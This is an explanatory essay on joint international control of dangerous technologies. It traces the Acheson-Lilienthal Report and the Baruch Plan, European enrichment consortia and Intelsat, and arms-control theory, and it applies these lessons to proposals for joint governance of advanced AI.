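# Joint multinational control of a dangerous technology: how it is designed and where it fails

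## What joint control means and which arrangements have tried it

Under joint control, two or more states together own a single capability, operate it or hold the power to use it. Governments have proposed or attempted this for atomic bombs, the plants that make their explosive material, communications satellites and a space station. More recently, researchers have proposed it for advanced artificial intelligence. The states in such an arrangement are its partners, and all other states are outsiders.

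The boldest version of joint control is also one of the oldest. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes wanted a policy on the international management of atomic energy. He gave the job to a committee under his undersecretary, Dean Acheson, who brought in a board of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and was led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The State Department published the result that March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

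The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, run every reactor and separation plant that could produce bomb material, and do the research on explosives. Countries and private organisations would still do most other research and run the safer kinds of reactor, under licence. Bernard Baruch took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June. Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts that it failed to win support and an arms race followed.

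### Where joint control begins and ends

Under a ban, states promise to do without a capability, or at least not to use it. Inspection checks whether states keep a promise while they continue to run their own facilities. Joint control changes who runs the facilities. For a reactor that makes plutonium, one of the two usual bomb materials, a ban means that the state pledges not to put the plutonium into weapons. If the ban comes with inspection, foreign officials visit the reactor and account for what it makes. Under the Authority, an international staff would have run the reactor on the state's territory, and the state would have taken over the electricity as it left the plant.

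The consultants rejected inspection as a sole safeguard because they expected national rivalry to defeat it, but they kept it in their plan, under which the Authority would have surveyed the world for illicit mines. Jointly run plants can also have inspectors, as the European ones do.

An alliance also differs from joint control. Japan has no nuclear weapons and relies on an American promise of protection, but the United States keeps the weapons and decides whether to use them. NATO nuclear sharing is close to the border between such a promise and joint control. The United States keeps the bombs, while some allies supply aircraft and crews trained to carry them, so a strike by an allied aircraft needs both governments to act. This gives those allies a limited share of the power to use nuclear weapons, since the United States can use the rest of its arsenal alone.

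Joint control also differs from a commercial supply agreement. In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, published a review of the options for civilian nuclear fuel by a group of practitioners from 26 states. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* sorted these options into supply guarantees without shared ownership, conversion of national plants into multinational ones, and construction of new joint plants. A state with only a supply guarantee is a customer, and joint control starts when it gets a share in the plant or a part in running it.

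### Four things that partners can share

"Sharing a project" can mean at least four things:

- Ownership is legal title to the plant, the material or the company, usually with a claim on its profits or its product.
- Votes are a say in what the project does. A partner has a veto if it alone can stop a decision that the others support. A threshold rule, which may be legal or technical, requires at least *k* of *n* partners to agree before something can happen.
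- Custody is physical possession of the capability, whatever the title deeds or the voting rules provide.
- Knowledge is the ability to build and run the thing again somewhere else.

The IAEA group drew a similar distinction using two scales. One measured a state's involvement, from a supply contract through ownership, management and operation up to joint research and design. The other measured its access to the technology: full access, know-how for assembly and maintenance, know-how for operation only, or none. A state can be fairly heavily involved and still have no access to the technology.

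Iran owned an indirect share of Eurodif, a consortium that produced reactor fuel material at a plant in France. According to a document that the Federation of American Scientists posted in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran held 40% of a holding company, Sofidif, which held 25% of Eurodif, giving Iran an indirect stake of 10%. A spokesperson for the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran could influence Eurodif only through its minority share in Sofidif, which took part in the work of Eurodif's supervisory board. By 2007, sanctions had also frozen Iran's dividends.

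The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain a veto over using the atomic bomb against third parties, but the United States kept control of the plants and the finished weapons.

### Dual use, and what there is to control

A technology is dual-use when the same equipment or material, such as uranium, serves peaceful and military ends. The consultants of 1946 described atomic energy for peace and for bombs as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent".

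A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain a fast chain reaction. This is usually plutonium, which forms inside reactors, or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share. According to the IAEA group, natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the most common power reactors need about 3.5%, and weapons usually use about 93%.

States that share a plant for enriching reactor fuel also share most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, whatever their purpose in building the plant. Natural uranium contains about 142 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235 (99.3 ÷ 0.7). Reactor fuel enriched to 3.5% contains about 28, and bomb material enriched to 93% contains fewer than one for every ten atoms of uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore already removed about four fifths of what a bomb-maker needs to remove. In terms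 of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, the halfway point is even lower. According to the IAEA group, going from 0.7% to 2% takes as much work as going from 2% to 93%.

For AI, the corresponding objects are compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, a physical input with a supply chain that states might control. The comparison is weaker for weights, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, so an inventory check that would reveal missing uranium would not reveal the theft. Hatz also reports broader objections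 from critics, who say that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that it is hard to detect, and that private firms do much of the development.

Proposals for joint AI projects usually aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work. Definitions vary, even within one organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds the requirement that AGI do this work more cheaply than those humans.

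### Why decisive power strains an agreement

Ordinary joint ventures survive quarrels because a partner that breaks the agreement normally loses more than it gains. It faces a lawsuit, loses the other partner's future business, and seldom wins a permanent advantage. This changes when the venture controls a capability that gives its holder decisive power. A partner that seizes the capability may gain more than further cooperation could offer, and the other partner may then be too weak to enforce a court judgment.

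Even a largely commercial agreement shows a trace of the problem. Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company, is based on the Treaty of Almelo, which the UK government published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1970). If talks fail to resolve a dispute, a partner may take it to arbitration unless another partner objects on security grounds, so arbitration is least dependable in the disputes that matter most.

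A country that controls a dangerous technology alone can frighten others even if it does nothing wrong. The consultants wrote in 1946 that, with all the American bomb plants inside the United States, other nations could seek security only by trusting America's peaceful purposes or by running secret atomic programmes of their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues that other states may fear that a country with a national project to build advanced AI will use it to undermine their security, sovereignty, prosperity and prestige.

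*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a successful global AI project could itself become powerful compared with a single signatory state. The consultants had a similar worry about their own plan. They wanted the Authority to take over no more work than security required, in case so much central power seemed too much to accept in exchange for security.

### The two suspicions

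Partners in a project of this kind suspect each other of two things, and a design that addresses only one is not much use.

One risk is seizure, in which a partner takes sole control of shared facilities or materials on its own territory. In the nuclear form, which the IAEA group called "breakout", the host expels the foreign staff, leaves the treaty that obliges it to accept inspection, and runs the plant alone. What the other partners can do depends on the warning time, the interval between a visible violation and the moment the violator gains a usable advantage. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a state seizing the Authority's plants would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war. It proposed distributing the plants among nations, so that a seizure in one place would leave the others with similar plants of their own, because it did not expect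 guards to hold a plant against the host country.

The other suspicion is that a partner will run a secret rival project beside the shared one. A joint plant can make this easier. The IAEA group warned that a declared facility gives cover to an undeclared one, because it explains away the expertise, purchases and research, and even traces of enriched uranium that might otherwise reveal the secret plant. Urenco's partners accepted limited restrictions on rival work. Under the Treaty of Almelo, none of them may exploit the centrifuge process commercially outside the partnership, and a partner planning new commercial research must first offer it to the joint company and wait four months for an acceptance. Forethought's 2026 proposal for AI addresses both suspicions, with kill switches in the data centres to guard against seizure and a ban on members' frontier training runs outside the project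 to prevent secret rivals.

The remedies conflict. Spreading plants and expertise among the partners reduces what a seizure would gain, but it also teaches each partner more that it could use in secret. Eurodif kept its plant and technology in France, so the other shareholders learned nothing they could copy but depended on French goodwill. The IAEA group thought highly of both European consortia on proliferation grounds, but its praise for Eurodif did not mean that the other shareholders could rely on getting their fuel.

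### The cases

Governments have tried joint control in very different settings, and the stakes differed as much as the designs.

| Arrangement | Dates | Partners | What they shared, or meant to share | Did it come into being? | Decisive power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority | Proposed 1946 | UN members | Ownership and operation of all dangerous nuclear work | No | Yes |
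| Wartime US-British bomb project | 1943–46 | United States, Britain, Canada | Some knowledge; a British veto on use | Yes | Yes |
| Sino-Soviet nuclear aid | 1957–60 | Soviet Union, China | Knowledge and equipment; a promised sample bomb never arrived | In part | Yes |
| NATO nuclear sharing | From the late 1950s | United States, several allies | Delivery and planning; US custody of the bombs | Yes | Yes |
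| Urenco | From 1970 | Britain, West Germany, Netherlands | Ownership, votes, centrifuge knowledge | Yes | One step away |
| Eurodif | From 1973 | France, Belgium, Italy, Spain, Iran | Ownership and output; France kept the knowledge | Yes | One step away |
| Intelsat | 1964–2001 | United States, European states, Canada, Japan, Australia; others later | Ownership, votes, technical information | Yes | No |
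| International Space Station | From 1998 | United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, European states | Operation, with the hardware divided among partners | Yes | No |

In the four cases that involved nuclear weapons, no leading state placed finished weapons under common ownership. The proposed Atomic Development Authority was never created. A 1946 American law cut Britain off from US nuclear information, and Moscow withdrew its experts from China in 1960. NATO nuclear sharing has lasted, but the United States keeps custody of the weapons.

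The enrichment companies are harder to classify. Their product is reactor fuel, but their technology can also make bomb material. Seizure was therefore a real concern at Urenco, where two of the three partners had no nuclear weapons, but much less of one at Eurodif, whose host country already had them. Money was also an important motive. The IAEA group judged that neither company was created with the explicit aim of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Urenco's main motive was commercial.

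The table makes joint control look somewhat more successful than it has been, because most of its rows describe arrangements that were built. The IAEA group reviewed earlier initiatives for multilateral nuclear cooperation and found no tangible results. It blamed weak economic incentives, national pride, worries about supply, and a feeling at the time that proliferation was not a serious enough danger.

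Intelsat, which built and ran a global system of communications satellites, had strategic value. Forethought traces American support for it to the contest with the Soviet Union for prestige and for influence in developing countries. But armed forces set up their own satellite systems, and a member that left could not have used Intelsat to overpower the rest. Similarly, a partner deprived of the space station would lose money, research and standing, but would not be left defenceless against another partner. Both cases offer good evidence on how states divide votes and labour, but very little on whether a partner would resist seizing something decisive, because neither project contained such a thing.

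## Why rivals would share a capability instead of inspecting each other

The consultants who proposed joint ownership in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) had started with inspection, as most people who thought seriously about the bomb did. They studied it in some detail and unanimously rejected it as a sole safeguard. Their reasons have more to do with how rivals behave when each has a dangerous plant at home than with measuring instruments.

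### The case against inspection alone

Peaceful and military nuclear work overlap so much that a state can run a plant without breaking a promise not to make bombs. If that is all the state has promised, an inspector who finds a plant running has to work out what the state will do with the product. Other states cannot safely wait for the answer, because a government could build atomic bombs secretly and use them without warning.

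The consultants thought no single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to follow the material through every stage and along every possible route. They would also need to know as much about each plant as the people running it. The technology was changing quickly, and an operator who found a new method could hide it from inspectors who had never heard of it. To keep up, the agency would have to do its own research and development as well as inspections.

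The consultants doubted that inspection would attract good enough people, because policing and auditing offered scientists a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They cited an estimate that one nationally run diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would question staff of every rank, keep track of where scientists and probably students worked, and see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone, and they thought it inevitable that officials somewhere would bribe or threaten inspectors, or be accused of it.

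The consultants argued that suspicion could lead even states that had sincerely given up the bomb to cheat. A government that fears another country is doing secret work has a motive to begin its own, even if it would have preferred that nobody did any. Inspection would sustain the suspicion, because inspectors would be openly questioning the host's good faith on every visit. Meanwhile, each state could lawfully build up mines, plants and skills that would serve as a military reserve.

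The staffing problem is a weaker reason than the overlap or the suspicion. Better pay and organisation might solve much of it, and the consultants did not show how they derived the figure of 300. The overlap and the suspicion are harder to remove because they last as long as rival governments run the dangerous plants.

### What the Authority would own, and what nations would keep

The consultants' remedy was to change what was legal, for example by letting only an international body mine uranium. A mine run by anyone else would then be a violation whatever its purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light". Other states could react to it before any bomb material existed, without having to prove what the owner intended. This met one of the consultants' main requirements for any plan, that danger signals be unambiguous and come early enough for other nations to act.

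The idea depends on uranium being indispensable. The consultants were confident that nobody could make atomic explosives or power on a significant scale without it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron could have served instead.

They then had to decide which activities the Atomic Development Authority would take over. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classes an activity as dangerous if it solves any one of three problems for a bomb-maker: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, or making a weapon from that fissile material.

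| Activity | Who would run it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Authority | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Running plutonium-producing reactors and plants that extract the plutonium | Authority | Makes bomb material, with power as a by-product |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority | Leads directly to weapons |
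| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | Contributes nothing to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and firms, under licence | Involves too little material |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Nations and firms, under licence and some supervision | Diversion would take an estimated two or three years to yield a few bombs |

Denaturing means mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element, so that the mixture can fuel a reactor but is hard to use in a bomb. Chemical processing cannot separate the two isotopes, so a state would need something like an enrichment plant to do it.

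This part of the line needed clarification almost at once. In April 1946, less than two weeks after the government released *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, issued a statement on denaturing. They estimated that building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. If the plants already existed, it might take only months. Other states could therefore rely on denaturing for a delay only if they were reasonably sure that no secret separation plant existed. The scientists still expected denaturing to help. The consultants had already warned that the line would not stay fixed.

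Nations would run the licensed reactors on leased fuel that the Authority still owned. They would submit their designs for approval, and the lease would give the Authority's staff a right of entry. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes these visitors as mostly engineers who would help run the reactor and notice anything odd while they were there. The only systematic inspection would be the search for raw materials, and the Authority's geologists could return to any region when new knowledge justified another survey. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the state to open the site.

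The consultants believed that a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too large to hide. That looks overconfident, since Iraq concealed the extent and progress of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War. But Iraq had a lawful civilian programme, and the Authority was meant to remove much of the cover that such a programme provides.

### Two objections to an owner

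An authority that owns the dangerous plants concentrates power, which is one reason the consultants limited its monopoly to the dangerous work. They also expected a monopoly over all atomic work to revive some of the suspicion and deceit they associated with inspection. Finally, they wanted outside laboratories to stay active so that the Authority's experts would keep in touch with other people who understood the subject.

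That still leaves open who would control the Authority. It would choose which mines to work and where to keep stockpiles, and it might withdraw permission for an activity that new discoveries had made dangerous. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the Authority's accountability to the United Nations and to individual nations still had to be worked out. The report was not a draft charter, and the Department of State released it as a basis for discussion, not as policy. The gap is still serious, because a state that captured the Authority would gain influence over mines, bomb material and weapons research, whereas corrupting an inspectorate would let it hide its own cheating.

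Sharing can also create a capability that nobody would otherwise have built. The Authority would have done research on atomic explosives so that no one else could overtake it. It would also have produced large amounts of fissile material, because the safe power reactors could not make their own fuel. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would need about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, and that the Authority would have to stockpile fuel before the safe reactors could start. If states had done without atomic power, there would have been no stockpile.

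The consultants thought a ban on weapons research would be hard to enforce and would leave the world dangerously ignorant of what might be possible. They also believed that other nations had an overwhelming incentive to develop atomic energy. If they were right, the Authority would mostly have replaced national programmes that were coming anyway. That defence would not work for a project that no partner could have afforded or managed alone, so the case for a joint project depends heavily on what the partners would do without it.

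### A race game

A small game shows how the value of cheating affects how much inspection states need. The numbers are illustrative. Two states promise not to build a powerful capability. Each gets 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both race to build it. A state that races secretly while the other keeps its promise gets 4 if it goes undetected. If the other state finds out in time, it races too, and the cheater gets 1.

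If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating yields 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p* on average. Keeping the promise yields 3, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 1/3, and inspectors who catch half of all cheating are good enough.

Now suppose the payoff from undetected racing is 10. Cheating then has an expected payoff of 10 − 9*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection, so restraint is better only when *p* is above 7/9 (about 78%). If inspectors catch half of all cheating, its expected payoff is 5.5, nearly twice the 3 from restraint. For an undetected payoff of *T*, restraint is better only when the chance of detection exceeds (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1).

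| Prize for undetected racing | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

So the more decisive the capability, the closer to perfect the inspectors have to be. They also have to be quick, because the game assumes that a detected cheater falls back to 1, which requires the other state to have enough time to catch up or to stop the cheater by other means. Discovering the cheating after the cheater has a usable advantage counts as a failure of detection.

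To include suspicion in the game, suppose a state gets 0 if it keeps its promise while the other races undetected, and inspectors catch 80% of cheating. With a prize of 10, a state facing an honest rival gets 3 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. If the rival is secretly racing, the state gets 0.8 from restraint and 1 from racing. The gap is 0.2 in each case, in opposite directions, so the state should race once it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to be cheating. With a prize of 4, that threshold rises to 87.5%. The inspectors are equally good in both cases, but the larger prize makes it much easier for suspicion to start a race, which is close to what the consultants feared.

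Under joint ownership, any dangerous plant outside the Authority would be illegal, which makes cheating easier to recognise. A would-be cheater would have no lawful mines or enrichment plants to build on, so the others would have longer to respond. Joint ownership might also make cooperation worth more, for instance by providing cheap power. If mutual restraint were worth 5 instead of 3, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating for a prize of 10 would fall from 7/9 to 5/9.

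The game leaves out seizure, which happens in plain view, so a higher chance of detection does nothing to stop it.

### When inspection itself is a threat

Political scientists have since developed a more general theory of why rivals fail to reach agreements that would benefit them both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon examined why states fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state may be unable to make a believable promise to keep a bargain, because it will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. If a state expects its rival to grow stronger and then demand more, it may attack while it still can. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks.

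Fearon later argued, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), that states can enter a costly arms competition even without doubts about each other's motives. Arms bought for deterrence make peace more expensive, and therefore less attractive, for the state that buys them. Its rival then needs more arms to deter an attack, and the cycle repeats. On this account, reassuring a rival about one's intentions would not be enough to end the competition.

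Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states do not solve the problem by inspecting each other thoroughly. In their model one state can arm, and the other monitors it and can respond by attacking or by arming as well. When the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence, a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The left side is what the arming state risks by cheating. *S* is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if its programme succeeds and becomes known (probability λ), or if the other state detects the programme before it succeeds (probability τ(1 − λ)). The right side is the temptation to cheat. *W* is what the state can expect from a conflict once it is newly armed, *V* is what it gets if the other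 side punishes it, and *k* is the cost of trying. The factor δ discounts the future. As in the simple game, a larger prize requires better detection.

But Coe and Vaynman also concluded, contrary to the consultants, that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however large the prize. The inspected state could open up until cheating was nearly certain to be caught, and both sides would save the cost of racing. In practice, inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. Monitoring has to reveal enough to satisfy the inspecting state without giving it an advantage that it would rather use than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of openness does both. Coe and Vaynman say their main results hold when both states can arm.

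After the Gulf War the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Thorough inspection meant visiting his palaces and questioning the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct visits to places like the palaces, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

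Coe and Vaynman found a similar pattern between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships without requiring inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could count them in the dockyards. They reached no deal on armies and air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how badly prepared it was, and France would not accept limits without inspections.

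Better inspection methods also eased the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators limited inspectors' access. For example, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

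The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (summarised by New Books Network, 2026) that political uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also open the way to arms control.

An international body could see everything and report only whether a state was complying, but Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides believe the body is impartial and proof against spies, and the inspection teams in Iraq were not. The Atomic Development Authority would have faced the same difficulty, because its foreign geologists and engineers would have worked inside every country that had uranium or a plant. Joint ownership reduces how much inspectors have to look for, but a secretive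 government would still have to let outsiders in.

### Why nuclear inspection worked better than the consultants expected

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the variation by two properties. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. States need more intrusive checks when it is low. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated, inspectors who come to check one thing will learn about many others. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases.

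| Technology | Cases | Examples | What states tended to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970 | Reached agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspectors' access |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Accepted intrusive inspection or limited only some activities |
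| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones from 2006, biotechnology from 1953 | Almost never reached agreement |

The one agreement in the last row is the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has serious verification problems. That fits the theory, but five cases are few, and the scholars who classified the technologies also judged why the negotiations failed. The causes are also hard to separate. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets. Both developments happened within a few years of each other.

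Nuclear technology is the important case for the consultants' argument because many governments later accepted something close to the arrangement the consultants had called hopeless. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but could keep enrichment plants and reactors under national control, with IAEA inspectors checking their use. Vaynman and Volpe think governments could accept this because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so an inspector learns little else of military value. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspection could reassure Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

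So the consultants were wrong to think that inspecting national plants could never provide useful security. But their hardest case remains untested, because the treaty did not require the existing nuclear powers to disarm first. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any. A secret West German bomb would have alarmed a superpower with a large arsenal without being decisive, but it might have been decisive in the disarmed world that the consultants were planning for.

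Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the last row of the table, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it will be used almost everywhere. That makes inspection difficult, and it may make joint ownership difficult too. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, so an international monopoly over it would have had little effect on ordinary industry. An authority that owned a technology most of the economy relied on would be far harder to accept, unless its partners could agree on a small, dangerous part that it alone would run.

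## How a leading state gives up its advantage in stages: the Baruch Plan

The consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority mostly described it in full operation, when no nation would own atomic bombs, the material for them or the plants that make that material. In 1946 the United States owned all three and would have to give them up under the plan. The order of the steps mattered because the plan could collapse partway and leave each country with whatever it still had.

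A state with a lead wants controls to be working before it discloses secrets or disarms. Otherwise it may give up its weapons and then discover that a rival has kept a secret programme. The state that is behind wants the leader to disarm first. If the weaker state opens its territory and stops its own work while the leader is still armed, it becomes weaker still, and the leader has less reason to disarm. This disagreement over what should come first persisted throughout the UN talks on atomic energy, from 1946 until they lapsed in 1949.

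### How stages entered American policy

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace the emphasis on stages to a memorandum that Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, wrote in November 1945. Under his plan, nations would first exchange basic science through a UN agency. They would then accept inspections while gradually sharing information about materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage.

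The same month, the United States, Britain and Canada jointly recommended that a UN commission work in separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The Soviet Union accepted the principle at a conference in Moscow in December. Wu (1972) reports in *The Baruch Plan* that it did so mainly in return for a close link between the new UN Atomic Energy Commission and the Security Council, where it had a veto. The talks later stalled over both the stages and the veto.

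The consultants were reluctant to write about stages. In their first draft, they said little on the subject except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Acheson's committee, to which they reported, wanted more. Bush, a member of the committee, argued that if the United States gave up its monopoly on the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army.

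Acheson expected the early stages to show whether other nations were cooperating before the United States had given up much. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the schedule to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants feared that this would write distrust of other nations into the plan and make it look American-made. They gave in, partly because somebody else would have written the section otherwise.

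### The schedule in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The consultants separated the steps that had a fixed order from those governments could arrange as they liked. Control of raw materials had to come first, since the Authority could not reliably control anything else while uranium was unaccounted for. The Authority could also open laboratories, permit research with radioactive tracers and small reactors, and perhaps begin keeping accounts of what the American plants produced.

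The consultants left the timing of the larger concessions to negotiation. These concessions covered the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made bomb material; the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos; and the stocks of bombs and bomb material. Acheson explained in his covering letter, which Wu quotes, that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened, but would have to stop at some later, unspecified stage.

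*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* has a separate schedule for information:

- During the negotiations, the United States would disclose enough for other governments to understand the problem. This was mostly theory and description of peaceful uses, with almost no practical know-how.
- After governments had ratified a charter, the Authority would receive everything the United States knew about each field that it took over, beginning with raw materials. It would need some of this early in order to plan.
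- The United States could keep its knowledge of weapons until the Authority began research on explosives, which the charter might put off to a late date.

The consultants used a secret study from December 1945 to judge how much the first disclosures would give away. In it, seven senior scientists from the bomb project had sorted American secrets into three classes: those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep unless effective international control existed. The negotiators would need facts that were already public, some secrets from the first class, and about a third of those in the second. The seven scientists had favoured releasing all of these secrets sooner or later for America's own good, even without a treaty.

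The consultants still admitted that the disclosures could help a state acting in bad faith. They could not say whether the information would save a rival "a year or so" or make no significant difference. But they expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever the United States did. On that view, the plan required the United States to give up the last years of a monopoly it would lose anyway.

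They also considered what would happen if the plan failed midway. The American plants and stockpiles would still be in the United States, so the country would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This advantage would come to depend less on secrets and more on the plants and stockpiles themselves. It would disappear only when the plan was complete and the Authority had distributed plants and stockpiles among nations.

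### Why the reassurance was also a threat

Soviet officials could see that wherever the plan broke down, the United States would have bombs or the plants to make them, and the Soviet Union would have neither. By then the Soviet Union would have let foreign geologists survey its uranium. Once the Authority controlled the ore, a Soviet bomb programme would have no lawful supply.

By a rough calculation, even a failed transition could have delayed the first Soviet bomb by two years. The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945 and produced a bomb four years later. Suppose the Soviet Union had stopped work after one year to join the plan, and the plan had collapsed in August 1949. The Soviet Union would have had three years of work left. If American disclosures had saved it one year, its first bomb would have come in August 1951.

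More generally, a follower that suspends its programme for *T* years and saves *s* years through disclosures finishes *T* − *s* years later than it would have alone. The plan is therefore a bad risk for the follower if the transition is slow and the early disclosures are small, as they were in the American schedule. *T* − *s* also understates the delay, because a programme that has dispersed its staff cannot restart exactly where it stopped.

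Meanwhile, the leading state could keep building bombs. According to figures that Zaidi and Dafoe collected, the United States had about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. If the transition had taken place over those years with no limit on production, the gap in weapons would have widened.

By locating Soviet mines and plants, the survey of raw materials would also have given American military planners some of the intelligence they lacked for choosing targets in the Soviet Union, which they found very difficult. Several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union got a bomb. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security was therefore most severe in the first stage, when the United States still had all its bombs.

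Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiations to a card game. The Soviet Union's two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could stop after the early stages having lost very little.

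### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. He kept the Authority and the stages they had proposed, although Zaidi and Dafoe find that he shifted mining and refining to private industry. His most contentious addition was punishment for violations.

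The consultants had relied on a warning time of about a year, long enough for other countries to go to war with conventional weapons. Baruch put it at three months to a year and thought new technology might shorten it. A debate in the Security Council could use up that time, and a veto could prevent any action. He therefore wanted governments to agree on penalties in advance and to give up the right to veto them. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed the idea as unworkable, but Truman approved it.

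Critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought that abolishing the veto, as Baruch wanted, had little practical value. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a Security Council vote, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto would not change their minds. The Soviet Union had more reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the Council. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

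Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a convention prohibiting the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their existing bombs within three months after it took effect. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Gromyko wanted governments to consider enforcement measures only after the convention was in operation.

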